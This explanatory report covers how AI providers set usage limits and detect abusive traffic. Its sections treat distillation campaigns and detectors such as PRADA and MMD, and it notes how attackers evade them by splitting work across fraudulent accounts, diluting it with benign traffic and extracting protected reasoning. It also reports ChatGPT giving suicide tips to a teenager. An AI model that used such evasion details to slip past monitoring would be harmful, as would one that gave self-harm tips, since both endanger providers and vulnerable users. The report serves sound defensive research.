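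The burst matters a lot over a minute but hardly at all over a day, so such a limit is easy to misjudge. Farkiani and colleagues equate their 500 requests in five minutes with 144,000 a day, but that counts the opening burst 288 times, once for every five minutes. Their bucket would accept at most 115,300 requests in a day. This doesn't affect their experiments, which last only minutes. However, the access log they used averages 131,000 requests a day, so a provider that relied on the 144,000 figure would expect to accept all of an average day's traffic and would have to turn away at least 12% of it.

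Burst size and refill rate therefore need separate baselines. For example, a law firm's software might summarize documents at a steady 60 requests per minute, while 200 pupils at a school all submit a question at the start of each hour. A plain cap that suited both would have to allow 200 requests per minute, or 12,000 an hour, which is 60 times what the school uses. A bucket with a capacity of 200 and a refill of 60 per minute also suits both, but allows at most 3,800 requests an hour.

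To find the refill rate, a provider can take each legitimate customer's average rate over a long period, such as a day, and choose a percentile of those averages. It then replays each customer's log at that refill rate and works out the smallest bucket that would have accepted every request:

*B*_i = the largest value, over all periods in the log, of (requests in the period − *r* × minutes in the period)

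A percentile of these values gives the capacity. The refill rate has to be set first, because a lower rate means customers need a bigger bucket to get through the same busy period. The two percentiles must share one α, because either setting can restrict a customer. The refill rate provides nearly all of the protection against abuse that depends on volume. In the example, the burst adds 200 requests a day to the 86,400 that the refill allows.

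Retries can distort both baselines. Farkiani and colleagues note that in most services refused requests still count toward the limit, so software that retries immediately uses up more of its allowance. A provider that counts every request it receives will overestimate what its customers wanted to do. How much a refusal disrupts a customer's work also depends on the customer's software. In a test with 800 requests from the access log, the researchers had clients slow down after a refusal and speed up after a success. This cut refusals by 70% compared with the common method of retrying after random waits, though the job took 21% longer.

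### Limits based on a judgment of harm

Some limits don't come from usage data. California's SB 243, the state's first law on companion chatbots, requires a reminder at least every three hours during continuing use for users the operator knows are minors (LegiScan, *Senate Bill No. 243*, 2025). The reminder must tell the user to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. It is not a cap, because the user can continue afterward.

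Governor Gavin Newsom signed its replacement, SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on September 10, 2026. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), operators that admit users under 18 must by default limit them to one hour in a continuous session and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. The daily limit covers all the companion chatbots that one operator controls, so a teenager who uses three companies' chatbots could still spend six hours a day on them. The law does not define a session or set a minimum break. If a short pause is enough to start a new session, the daily limit will matter more than the one-hour limit.

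*Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and that most of the new duties begin on July 1. SB 243's reminder is still in force, but the new law repeals it without setting a later date for the repeal. Read literally, the new law leaves California's minors without the reminder or the time limits for the first half of 2027.

The law does not tie its limit of one or two hours to how long teenagers usually chat. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the law is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after receiving tips from ChatGPT. In a California State Senate press release, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, one of the bill's authors, argued that technology companies had long put profit ahead of children's safety. If half of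 all teenage users chatted for more than two hours a day, a provider that followed the percentile rule would consider the limit far too strict, while a legislator who believes that long use is itself harmful could cite the same figure as a reason for the law.

Usage data can still help predict how many people, if any, such a limit will affect. The law can also produce false positives in the ordinary sense, when an operator mistakes an adult for a child. An operator that does not determine its users' ages must apply the protections to everyone, and it may lift the time limits only for users it actually knows are adults.

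Adam's Law also mentions limits on conversation length but gives no number. For users aged 16 and 17, an operator may let a chatbot remember earlier conversations by default only if it guards against the weakening of its safety measures, and the law lists limits on multi-turn conversations as one possible control.

Companies have set limits of this kind themselves. OpenAI's ChatGPT for teenagers, launched in August 2026, suggests a break after 90 minutes of use within three hours, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026). As with SB 243's reminder, users can choose whether to stop.

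Character.AI, the role-play site, went much further after several lawsuits accused it of endangering children. Fortune (2025) reported in October that the company would limit users under 18 to two hours of chat a day, reduce that over the following weeks, and end open-ended chat for them by November 25. The company had decided that open-ended chat was unsuitable for them in any amount. No percentile of teenage use could have led to a limit of zero, because that limit stops every legitimate user in the group.

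Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy protection in October 2026 and kept the site running, as it told users in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). On December 2 it named the winning bidder for the platform, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), and said the new owner was committed to upholding the platform's safety standards. The buyer will have a practical reason to keep minors out because, as Eichen and Leong explain, an operator that identifies and excludes minors avoids most of Adam's Law, including the time limits, and only has to check ages and publish a description of how it does so.

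## How Microsoft and Anthropic set caps from usage data

Providers rarely explain how they set usage caps. Two exceptions are Microsoft, which limited conversations with its Bing chatbot in February 2023, and Anthropic, which announced weekly limits on Claude in July 2025. Each cited a figure from its own logs to show that few people would notice the limits, and each later changed them several times.

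### Bing Chat in 2023

Microsoft first opened the new Bing to a limited group of testers, with no cap on chat length. After a week, Microsoft reported that in sessions of 15 or more questions the chatbot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into answers that didn't fit its intended tone. The company suspected that very long chats confused the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone. The next morning, as GeekWire reported, the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose described a conversation with Bing so unsettling that he couldn't sleep afterward.

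On February 17, Microsoft capped chats at 5 turns per session and 50 per day. A user who reached 5 turns had to clear the conversation and start a new topic. Microsoft cited two findings from its data: the "vast majority" of users found their answers within 5 turns, and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. The company loosened the cap within days and kept going:

| Date (2023) | Turns per session | Turns per day |
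|---|---|---|
| February 17 | 5 | 50 |
| February 21 | 6 | 60 |
| Early March | 8 | 100 |
| March 8 | 10 | 120 |
| Mid-March | 15 | 150 |
| June 1 | 30 | 300 |

Microsoft's *The new Bing and Edge*, which announced the first increase, said users had asked for longer chats. The company again cited its data, which indicated that 6 turns per chat and 60 per day would allow the vast majority their "natural daily use". It also promised to stop counting ordinary web searches toward the daily total. About a week later, Microsoft added a turn counter because users found it hard to predict when they would have to start over.

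Microsoft's later reasons for raising the cap were about the model. gHacks' *Microsoft pumps Bing Chat sessions to 8 turns* reported the next increase, after which the cap briefly slipped back to 6 by mistake. On March 8, Yusuf Mehdi of Microsoft announced a cap of 10 turns and credited "steady progress with quality of experience", in a post reproduced in Digital Trends' *Microsoft tests the daily turn limit of Bing Chat once again* (2023). Endicott's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day* (2023) reported the increase to 15 turns, which came in about the same week that Microsoft confirmed Bing ran on GPT-4. Okemwa's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* (2023) covered the increase on June 1.

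### What the 1% figure could support

A chat that reached the original cap of 5 turns had 10 messages, counting the replies. A 50-message conversation is five times as long, or ten times as long if Microsoft counted only the user's messages, so the 1% covers only conversations far beyond the cap. Microsoft did not publish the share of conversations that went past 5 turns, which are the ones the cap would have interrupted.

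That share could have been much larger than 1%. On Chai, the companionship app, a tenfold increase in conversation length cuts the share of conversations that reach it by a factor of 12. If the tail of Bing's conversation lengths was as heavy, and 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages, about 6% would have had more than 10 and about 12% more than 5. Bing was a search tool and its tail may have been quite different, so these figures show only that the 1% figure is compatible with a cap that interrupted one conversation in ten.

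The statement about the "vast majority" is more relevant, but it is vague and concerns only people looking for answers. Microsoft had said two days earlier that people were also using the chat for "social entertainment", which it had not fully envisioned. The testers who did so probably had many of the long conversations.

A more basic problem is that the usage figures did not show how often the model went wrong at each turn, which Microsoft needed to know because its stated aim was to stop the model from becoming confused. The trouble it had described began at around 15 questions, three times the cap, and it did not explain why it chose 5 turns and not 10 or 14. A wide safety margin would have been defensible after that week's publicity, but the usage data could only help estimate how many people the margin would annoy.

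Internal data would not have revealed the trouble either. Microsoft said it was responding to a "handful of cases", and that its own testers would not typically have produced such long and intricate sessions. The public preview existed partly to find such unusual uses, but once Microsoft imposed the cap, the preview couldn't produce long sessions either. Raising the cap a few turns at a time let Microsoft see how the model behaved at each new length, and Mehdi described the March 8 increase as expanding the testing. That seems a sensible way to set a reliability cap when nobody knows at what length a model will start to fail, but it doesn't depend on any percentile of ordinary use.

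The daily cap is harder to explain, because clearing a conversation gives the model a fresh start, and a user's eleventh short chat of the day should be no more likely to confuse it than the first. Microsoft gave no separate reason for the daily cap in its February 17 notice. At four of the six steps the daily cap was exactly ten times the session cap, and at the other two it was 12 or 12.5 times. Microsoft may have simply multiplied the session cap by a round number.

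### Anthropic's weekly limits

By mid-2025, Anthropic limited how much its subscribers could use Claude in any five-hour period. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the largest plan also had a guideline of 50 five-hour sessions a month, or 250 hours, and that Anthropic might slow down customers who exceeded it. Running Claude around the clock for a month would take about 146 sessions, nearly three times the guideline.

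Some customers were doing just that with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. On July 28, 2025, Anthropic announced weekly limits that would apply from August 28, on top of the five-hour ones. It estimated that they would affect less than 5% of subscribers "based on current usage" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Anthropic said some people were running Claude Code continuously in the background, and one had used "tens of thousands" of dollars' worth of the models on a $200 plan. If that was at least $20,000 in one month, the usage was worth at least 100 times the subscription price.

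Anthropic's email to subscribers, *Claude Code weekly rate limits*, also gave account sharing and the reselling of access as reasons, both of which violated the company's policies. But Anthropic called continuous use "remarkable" and said it wanted to enable it. The same limit therefore applied to people who broke the rules and to enthusiastic customers who followed them but were expensive to serve.

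Anthropic did not say how much of the 5% was legitimate subscribers and how much was shared or resold accounts, so the figure is neither a false positive rate nor a detection rate. The limit would affect about 4% of legitimate subscribers if a fifth of the affected accounts were shared or resold, and about 1% if four-fifths were.

The period the estimate covers is also unclear. If it describes a typical week, the share of users who reach the limit at some point in a year could be higher, though probably not by much, since heavy use tends to come from the same people. The estimate might also become outdated, because use of coding agents was changing quickly.

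Anthropic gave approximate hours for each plan. According to VentureBeat, most subscribers to the $200 plan could expect 240 to 480 hours a week with Sonnet 4, and 24 to 40 hours with Opus 4, the company's most capable model at the time. One copy of Claude Code using Sonnet could therefore run for all 168 hours of the week and leave at least 72 hours of the allowance unused, if the user stayed within the five-hour limits and had a typical workload.

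So the weekly limit was poorly suited to the complaint about continuous use in itself. It mattered more to people who ran several copies at once or relied on Opus, whose allowance covered 14% to 24% of the week. Those users were all expensive to serve, which suggests that Anthropic was mainly rationing computing power.

A limit on total use can still make reselling less profitable. Resellers make money because a subscription's flat price is much lower than the API price for the same use. A weekly limit reduces how much use they can sell from each account, even if Anthropic hasn't identified them. Customers who ran out could buy more at API prices, which would let an honest company finish a project but leave a reseller with little margin. A reseller with many accounts could make up part of the loss. Anthropic published no figures on whether reselling declined.

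VentureBeat reported that many developers objected to the company punishing a large group for the actions of a few, though other users were more sympathetic. Businesses with long-running projects might also run out early. Stark (2025), in *Anthropic adds weekly limits to Claude, cites abuses*, described the existing frustration of hitting a limit just before a deadline and having to wait a few hours. With a weekly limit, the wait could be days. On Bing, someone who reached the session cap could start a new conversation at once, though without the context of the old one. A small share of users stopped by Anthropic's limit might therefore face more total disruption than a much larger share stopped by Microsoft's.

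### Changes since the weekly limits began

Anthropic's first changes were temporary. As a holiday gift, it doubled the five-hour and weekly limits of individual Pro and Max subscribers from December 25 to 31, 2025 (Anthropic, *Holiday 2025 usage promotion*, 2025). In March 2026 it doubled limits outside busy hours for two weeks. Toward the end of that promotion, it began to make the five-hour allowance run out faster on weekday mornings, Pacific time. pforret's *Timeline of Claude Session Limits* reports that users noticed their allowances draining quickly around March 23, and that an Anthropic engineer confirmed the change on March 26. A limit that tightens at busy hours is clearly meant to manage capacity, since the time of day doesn't make the same work more suspicious.

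New computing capacity then allowed larger increases. On May 6, Anthropic doubled Claude Code's five-hour limits for paid plans and ended the peak-hour reduction for Pro and Max. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* attributes these changes to the SpaceX deal and other recent deals. A week later, the company raised Claude Code's weekly limits by 50% under a promotion that it eventually extended through August (Anthropic, *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion*, 2026).

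At about the same time, Anthropic gave subscribers a separate monthly credit for outside tools such as OpenClaw. Users were angry, and some said they were switching to OpenAI's Codex. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) explained that a person might send dozens or perhaps hundreds of prompts a day, but automated work has no such natural limit. Separate allowances at least let the company avoid judging both kinds of use by one distribution.

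When Anthropic extended the 50% promotion on August 18, it said it hoped to make the increase permanent, but that capacity might be tight in the coming weeks. Vonk (2026), in *Claude Code weekly limits stay 50% higher, now through August 31*, found the two statements odd together. Vonk had adapted to the limits by scheduling heavy work just after each weekly reset. Habits like this make it harder to infer from the logs how people would behave under a different limit.

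The permanent increase, starting on September 14, was 25% over the original limit. That was a sixth less than users had during the promotion (125 instead of 150, taking the original limit as 100), and Reece (2026), who quoted the announcement, called it "actually bad news". Notebookcheck remarked that after four extensions the higher limit had come to feel normal.

On October 30, Anthropic renamed its two largest individual plans Max and Ultra and removed the five-hour limit for verified Ultra accounts. EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026) reported that weekly allowances stayed the same and that, to guard against fraud and abuse, newer accounts could remain under the five-hour limit until Anthropic had verified them. 林 (2026) explains in *Claude更名Ultra，已驗證帳號取消五小時額度限制* that verification is automatic and depends on factors such as the account's history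 and payment record, and that confirming a phone number is not enough.

By the end of November 2026, the free, Pro and Max plans all had both five-hour and weekly limits, according to Anthropic's *Plans & pricing*. Pro costs $20 a month when billed monthly. Max costs $100 and includes five times as much weekly use as Pro, and Ultra costs $200 and includes ten times as much, so weekly use is proportional to price across the three plans. Max also has a separate weekly limit for the company's Fable model, and Anthropic may impose further limits at its discretion, according to its *What is the Max plan?*

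### What governed the two caps

Neither company said it had chosen its cap from a percentile of usage. They could equally have chosen their caps for other reasons and then calculated the published shares to see how many users would be affected. That check is worthwhile, but it doesn't base the cap on ordinary use.

The later changes offer some evidence about what determined the limits. Microsoft raised its session cap sixfold in less than four months, mostly citing improvements in the chatbot. Anthropic both raised and lowered its limits, and it attributed its largest increases to the supply of computing power. Ordinary use may well have changed during these periods, but apart from Microsoft's remark about "natural daily use" in February 2023, the companies relied little on new measurements of it to explain the changes.

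Neither company published how much harm its cap prevented. Microsoft could have reported how often Bing gave bad answers at each turn of a conversation, before and after the cap, and Anthropic how many of the affected accounts were shared or resold. Without such figures, outsiders can't tell whether a looser cap would have worked as well.

Ultra's five-hour limit is the clearest case of one of these companies separating its control on abuse from its control on capacity. The weekly allowance still rations computing power for everyone on the plan, while the five-hour limit, which is aimed at fraudsters, now applies only to accounts that Anthropic has not yet verified. Anthropic lifts that limit based mainly on the account's record, so a verified customer can use up a week's allowance in a day or two.

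## Detecting unusual accounts and traffic

Abusive traffic can be ordinary on every measure that a service caps. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax collected Claude's answers in three campaigns to train rival models, a practice known as distillation or model extraction. The companies made more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 670 per account. If the average account lasted only a month, it made 22 exchanges a day, less than half the average of 53 requests per user per day in the API logs that Nixon and colleagues released. Some accounts were presumably much busier, but a cap low enough to stop the average one would also stop many legitimate businesses.

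The prompts could look ordinary too. Anthropic's example, which approximates real ones, asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and to support its insights with transparent reasoning. The pattern became clear only because hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of the prompt tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow capability.

Services look for such patterns with anomaly detection, which measures ordinary use and flags departures from it. Like a cap set at a percentile, it requires a baseline of benign use but no examples of abuse. It can combine many measures into one score and evaluate a group of requests or accounts together.

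### What services can measure

Volume is still useful when a service combines it with other facts about an account. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint US advisory, recommends watching for new accounts that immediately use the maximum allowed. Such an account never exceeds its cap, and an older customer might use just as much, but it stands out because it is both new and heavily used. The agencies also suggest comparing an account's use with its subscription and looking for throughput on the scale of a large enterprise.

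Timing can link accounts that look ordinary on their own. The DeepSeek accounts sent synchronized traffic in identical patterns, which suggested to Anthropic that someone was balancing one workload across them. Dividing the work keeps each account's volume moderate, but it also makes the accounts more alike than independent customers would be.

The requests themselves are repetitive, cover a narrow range of topics, and focus on whatever is most useful for training. In some prompts, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind an answer it had already completed. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published in September 2026, reports that operators with a similar aim manipulated OpenAI's models into reproducing protected reasoning, the internal record of how a model works through a task.

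Payment and network data help identify who is behind the requests. Anthropic used shared payment methods, IP addresses and request metadata to connect accounts and trace the distillation campaigns. These signals weaken when traffic passes through resellers. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated customers' requests. According to the US agencies, some third-party services also obscure user metadata automatically, and the companies spread their work over several providers. The agencies therefore want providers to compare what they see.

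### Distance from the mean

The simplest way to score one of these measures is to count how many standard deviations it lies from the average:

*z* = (*x* − *μ*) / *σ*

Here *x* is the account's value, and *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation among benign accounts. An alarm at a *z* of 3 would rarely flag legitimate users if use followed a bell curve, but it would flag far more of them with tails as heavy as those of Chai and PIPPA.

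The rule can also miss abuse, because extreme values in the baseline raise the cutoff. PIPPA's longest conversation, one user's role-play, raises it from about 418 messages to about 475. An abuser's script in the baseline would also raise it.

Taking logarithms first shrinks the extreme values, but doesn't always produce a bell curve. If a measure follows a power law throughout its range, its logarithm follows an exponential distribution, whose mean, measured from the smallest value, equals its standard deviation. A cutoff three standard deviations above the mean is then four times the mean, and e⁻⁴, or 1.8%, of values exceed it. That is 14 times the share on a bell curve, whatever the slope of the power law.

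A more reliable fix is to keep the score but stop assuming its distribution has a particular shape. The provider calculates the score for a large number of benign cases and sets the alarm threshold at a percentile of those scores, as it would for a cap. The false positive rate is then about right even for a bad score, though a better score improves the detection rate.

### Several measures at once

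Scoring each measure separately misses odd combinations. The Mahalanobis distance takes account of how measures normally vary together:

*D*²(*x*) = (*x* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*)

Now *x* is a list of measures for one account, *μ* lists the mean of each measure across benign accounts, and Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each measure varies and how strongly it varies with each of the others. Multiplying by the inverse, Σ⁻¹, gives less weight to differences in directions where benign accounts vary a lot. With a single measure, *D* is the absolute value of *z*.

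With two measures that have a correlation of *r*, and with *z*₁ and *z*₂ as their separate scores, the formula becomes

*D*² = (*z*₁² − 2*r*·*z*₁*z*₂ + *z*₂²) / (1 − *r*²)

Suppose the measures are the number of requests and the number of different topics, both on a logarithmic scale. Busy accounts tend to cover more topics, so *r* is 0.8. An account 1.5 standard deviations above the mean on both measures has a *D*² of 2.5. An account 1.5 standard deviations above the mean for requests but 1.5 below it for topics has a *D*² of 22.5. If the two measures followed a joint bell curve, about 29% of benign accounts would score at least as high as the first account, but only about one in 77,000 would score as high as the second. A separate alarm on each measure would treat the two accounts as equally ordinary, even though the second account's many requests on few topics fit the pattern of a distillation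 campaign.

The method still relies on means and covariances, which heavy tails distort just as they distort a standard deviation. It also assumes that ordinary users cluster around a single center. On a service used by developers and role-players, that center may lie between the two groups, where there are hardly any real users. An account there would get a low score despite being unlike any other. Setting the alarm at a percentile limits false positives but doesn't make the distance a good measure of how unusual an account is.

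### An account's own past

A service can also compare an account with its own past instead of with the whole population. A company whose software summarizes 40,000 documents every night uses far more than most accounts, but its usage is consistent with its own history. If a student's account goes from six messages a day to 300, the new level may be ordinary for the service as a whole, but it is 50 times what that student normally sends. A change like that might mean that someone has stolen or resold the account.

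An account's history doesn't help much if the account was fraudulent from the start, because its past use is just as abusive as its present use. New accounts also have little history. By the percentile rule for caps, an alarm that goes off on 1% of an account's normal days needs at least 99 days of that account's data, so the service has to compare a new account with other accounts instead.

The content of past requests can provide useful information sooner. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends looking for repeated near-copies of requests that the model has refused, and for rapid shifts in what a user seems to want. A single refused request means little, but ten slightly different versions of it suggest that someone is looking for wording the model will accept.

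In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) tested a system that stores each user's most suspicious past requests, up to 30 and regardless of age, and has a language model judge them together. With the larger of two models, this raised the detection score from 0.71 for single requests to 0.86 for users. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 means every harmful case ranks above every harmless one. The method requires a stable account to link each user's requests.

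### PRADA and the shape of a request stream

A traffic window is a batch of consecutive requests, from one account or many, that a detector evaluates as a whole. Methods that work on windows or longer streams analyze how the requests relate to one another, so they can find a campaign in which no single request looks suspicious.

*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) introduced an early method of this kind to protect image classifiers, such as a model that reads handwritten digits. Someone copying a classifier often starts with a few natural images and makes small, controlled changes to them to generate many artificial ones. For each new image, PRADA finds the distance to the nearest earlier image that the model put in the same class. The researchers expected these distances to roughly follow a bell curve for benign customers, and to pile up at a few values when a program was making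 the images.

Once PRADA has more than 100 distances, it discards any more than three standard deviations from their mean. It then calculates the Shapiro–Wilk statistic *W*, which lies between 0 and 1 and is close to 1 when data follow a bell curve. PRADA raises an alarm if *W* falls below a threshold. On handwritten digits, with a threshold of 0.96, it gave no false positives and detected two attacks after 120 and 130 requests, and a third after 5,560.

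Road signs were harder. A threshold of 0.87 gave no false alarms but missed one of four attacks. Raising it to 0.94 caught all four, but produced many false alarms on sequences of photographs of the same sign, which a self-driving car would send as it approached. The car's pictures of one sign are close to one another and far from those of the previous sign, so the distances don't form a bell curve even though the queries are legitimate.

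PRADA did much worse on text. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) applied PRADA's original procedure to written requests and found that it flagged benign streams slightly more often than attack streams (51.6% versus 49.0%).

### Comparing a window with benign traffic

Liu and colleagues' own detector compares each window of incoming requests with samples of real benign requests and measures how different they are, without assuming that benign traffic follows a particular distribution.

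The detector first uses an existing language model to turn each request into an embedding, a list of numbers that can be treated as a point in space. Requests with similar meanings lie close together. A function called a kernel, *k*, converts the distance between two points into a similarity, which is 1 for identical points and approaches 0 for distant ones. The researchers average four versions of the kernel, which differ in how quickly similarity falls with distance, so the result depends less on any one choice.

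The difference between two windows is then their maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For a window *X* of *m* requests and a window *Y* of *n* requests, the estimate of its square is

MMD² = [1/(*m*(*m*−1))] Σ_{*i*≠*j*} *k*(*x*_i, *x*_j) + [1/(*n*(*n*−1))] Σ_{*i*≠*j*} *k*(*y*_i, *y*_j) − [2/(*mn*)] Σ_{*i*,*j*} *k*(*x*_i, *y*_j)

In words, it is the average similarity within *X*, plus the average similarity within *Y*, minus twice the average similarity between them. If both windows come from the same kind of traffic, a request resembles those in the other window as much as those in its own, and the terms roughly cancel. With average similarities of 0.41 within one window, 0.40 within the other and 0.40 between them, the result is 0.01. A repetitive campaign might have an average similarity of 0.60 within its own window but only 0.38 with benign traffic, which gives 0.60 + 0.40 − 0.76, or 0.24.

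The researchers set the threshold using only benign requests. They draw 1,000 pairs of benign batches, calculate MMD² for each pair and take the 95th percentile as the threshold. To score a new window, they compare it with 20 benign reference batches of the same size and average the 20 MMD² values. The detector flags the window if this average is above the threshold, but it doesn't identify which requests caused the alarm.

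The formula also shows that if an attacker's requests make up a share *ρ* of a large window and the rest are other people's benign requests, the expected MMD² is *ρ*² times its value for pure attack traffic. This is because benign requests move the window's average position proportionally closer to the reference, and MMD² is the square of the distance between them. The signal is therefore one hundredth of its full strength at a share of 10%, and one four-hundredth at 5%.

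### What the experiments found

Liu and colleagues tested fourteen pairings of attack requests with normal requests. The attacks came from four published methods for copying a model, and the normal requests were mostly the kind of text the targeted model was built to handle. In one pairing, the attack requests were generated medical questions and the normal requests were medical conversations from WildChat; in another, the attacks used text derived from Wikipedia and the normal requests were movie reviews.

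For each pairing, the researchers put 80% of the normal requests in the reference pool and kept 20% to measure false positives. In each of three runs with different random draws, they tested windows of 1,500 requests: 50 benign windows, 50 pure attack windows and 50 windows at each of four mixtures in between.

The detector flagged 0.3% of benign windows, or about six of 2,100, and every pure attack window. It also caught every window in which attack requests made up 25% or 50% of the traffic. At 10% it caught 93.7%, and at 5% it caught 59.0%. (How many alarms would be correct in practice also depends on how rare attacks are.)

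These averages hide large differences between pairings. At a 10% share, the detector caught at least 99% of attack windows in twelve of the fourteen pairings, but only 61% and 51% in the other two. At 5%, detection ranged from 4% to 100%. The two hardest pairings both set Wikipedia text against questions based on Wikipedia articles (from the SQuAD and BoolQ datasets), where the subject matter differs little. When the normal requests were movie reviews from the IMDB dataset, the detector caught every attack window even at 5%. With reviews from the SST-2 dataset, it caught between 53% and 95%, depending on how the attacker had produced the requests. An attacker's share of the traffic is therefore a poor predictor of detection unless one also knows how closely the attack resembles that service's normal requests.

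A threshold at the 95th percentile should flag about 5% of benign windows, but this one flagged only 0.3%. This is probably because the researchers calculated the threshold from single comparisons but scored each new window by the average of 20, which varies less. When they used one reference batch instead of 20, the detector flagged 5.3% of benign windows. With five, it flagged 0.3%. A provider that wants a particular false positive rate should calibrate the threshold on the same averaged score it will use on live traffic.

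The strict threshold reduces detection. On five of the pairings, lowering it to the 90th percentile raised detection at a 5% share from 74.4% to 83.6%, while false positives rose from none to 1.6% of benign windows. Changing the embedding model mattered about as much. Across five models, detection at a 5% share ranged from 52.0% to 72.1% over all fourteen pairings.

### Other detectors on the same traffic

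The researchers also adapted six existing detectors to the same windows and embeddings, again setting the thresholds from benign traffic. Four of them appear here beside the MMD detector. SEAT counts pairs of very similar requests, and DATE is a neural network trained to detect anomalous text. The adapted PRADA still uses nearest-neighbor distances but now sets its alarm threshold from benign traffic.

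| Detector | Benign windows flagged | Attack windows caught, 5% share | 10% share | 25% share | Pure attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Mahalanobis | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 91.9% | 100.0% |
| SEAT | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 93.2% | 100.0% |
| DATE | 12.5% | 39.7% | 56.7% | 86.1% | 99.3% |
| PRADA, adapted | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 77.8% |

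Mahalanobis distance caught more of the most diluted attacks than MMD did, but it flagged one benign window in seven. The two detectors had very different false positive rates, so the 5% column alone doesn't show which is more sensitive. A fairer test would set both to the same rate. The comparison is clearer at a 10% share, where MMD caught more attacks and flagged far fewer benign windows.

Even the 14.2% figure is a poor guide to what a provider would experience. On the medical pairing, Mahalanobis distance flagged a third of benign windows on average, with a standard deviation of 47.1 percentage points across the three runs. Those figures are only possible if it flagged every benign window in one run and none in the other two. All the benign windows in a run came from the same pool of held-out requests, so they tended to pass or fail together. A provider that calibrated this detector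 once might therefore have flagged all of its benign traffic or none of it.

The same dependence makes MMD's 0.3% less certain than it would be if the 2,100 windows were independent. Still, its results were consistent, flagging at most 1.3% of benign windows on any pairing.

DATE's result on single requests was 0.495 on the scale where 0.5 is guessing. But averaging its scores over 1,500 requests separated nearly all the pure attack windows from benign ones, because a tiny difference in each request becomes detectable over enough requests.

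Machine-made requests can be more uniform than anything real customers write, and a detector that flags only anomalous text will miss these uniform requests. In one comparison, such a detector caught 64.3% of pure attack windows. When it also flagged unusually normal text, it caught 98.0%, with no increase in false positives.

### How large a window has to be

The MMD detector missed nearly all diluted attacks when windows were small. On the five pairings where Liu and colleagues varied the window size, it caught 74.4% of windows containing 5% attack traffic when each window held 1,500 requests, but 1.2% when each held 100. With 10% attack traffic, detection fell from 93.6% to 4.8%.

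The formula explains roughly why. Random variation in MMD² is inversely proportional to window size, so it is about 15 times as large in a window of 100 requests as in one of 1,500. The signal grows with the square of the attack share, so the share must be about √15, or 3.9, times as large to stand out equally well in the smaller window. An attack that makes up 19% of a 100-request window is therefore about as visible as one that makes up 5% of a 1,500-request window.

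But 1,500 requests is a lot for one person. At 26 messages a week, the average ChatGPT user in July 2025 would have taken more than a year to fill such a window. The average account in the campaigns that Anthropic described made fewer than 750 exchanges, so the company could have banned or lost the account before it made enough requests for the detector to work.

A provider can fill windows faster by pooling accounts, but pooling all of them would hide the attack. If all 16 million exchanges had taken place in a single week, they would have made up less than 0.1% of the 18 billion messages that ChatGPT handled weekly in mid-2025, and a typical window of 1,500 would have contained one or two of them. Pooling helps only if the provider groups the right accounts. Twenty accounts that share a payment method and send 75 requests each would fill one window, and if all twenty belonged to the same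 campaign, the window would contain only attack traffic. The provider would use payment and network data to decide which requests to judge together, and the window test to check whether their content was unusual.

Another option is to group requests by meaning. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, tested this on simulated cyberattacks divided among many accounts. A standard monitor first scores each request for suspiciousness. The system places the request in a cluster with similar ones from any account. When a cluster has collected enough moderately suspicious requests, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together and decides whether they belong to one attack. The system noticeably delayed only about 1% of requests.

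With ten benign conversations for every attack conversation, this system caught 81% to 87% of attacks and refused a request in 2.4% to 3.1% of benign conversations. The standard monitor alone caught 75% at a similar false positive rate. With a hundred benign conversations for every attack conversation, the system caught 66% and the standard monitor 55%, both at a false positive rate of about 1.5%. The researchers found that the system's advantage narrows as benign traffic grows very large, and a major chatbot would have far more benign traffic than they simulated.

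### Laboratory traffic and real services

The MMD detector's 0.3% false positive rate probably wouldn't carry over to individual accounts. Each benign window in the experiments was a random sample from the same dataset as the reference, but a real customer's requests are not a random sample of a service's traffic. An insurer's software, for example, may send only claims. Compared with a reference drawn from all customers' requests, the insurer's window would look repetitive and narrow, much as a campaign's would, and the detector can't identify which is harmful. The 0.3% rate is more relevant to windows that pool many customers with a stable mix of topics, or to an account that the provider compares with others doing the same work.

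The normal traffic was also simpler than what a chatbot receives. Across the fourteen pairings, it came from only about eight datasets, and researchers had assembled most of these to train or test models on tasks such as sorting news stories. Only the WildChat requests came from people using a chatbot. Another dataset was of hate speech, which counted as normal because the targeted model was built to classify such text.

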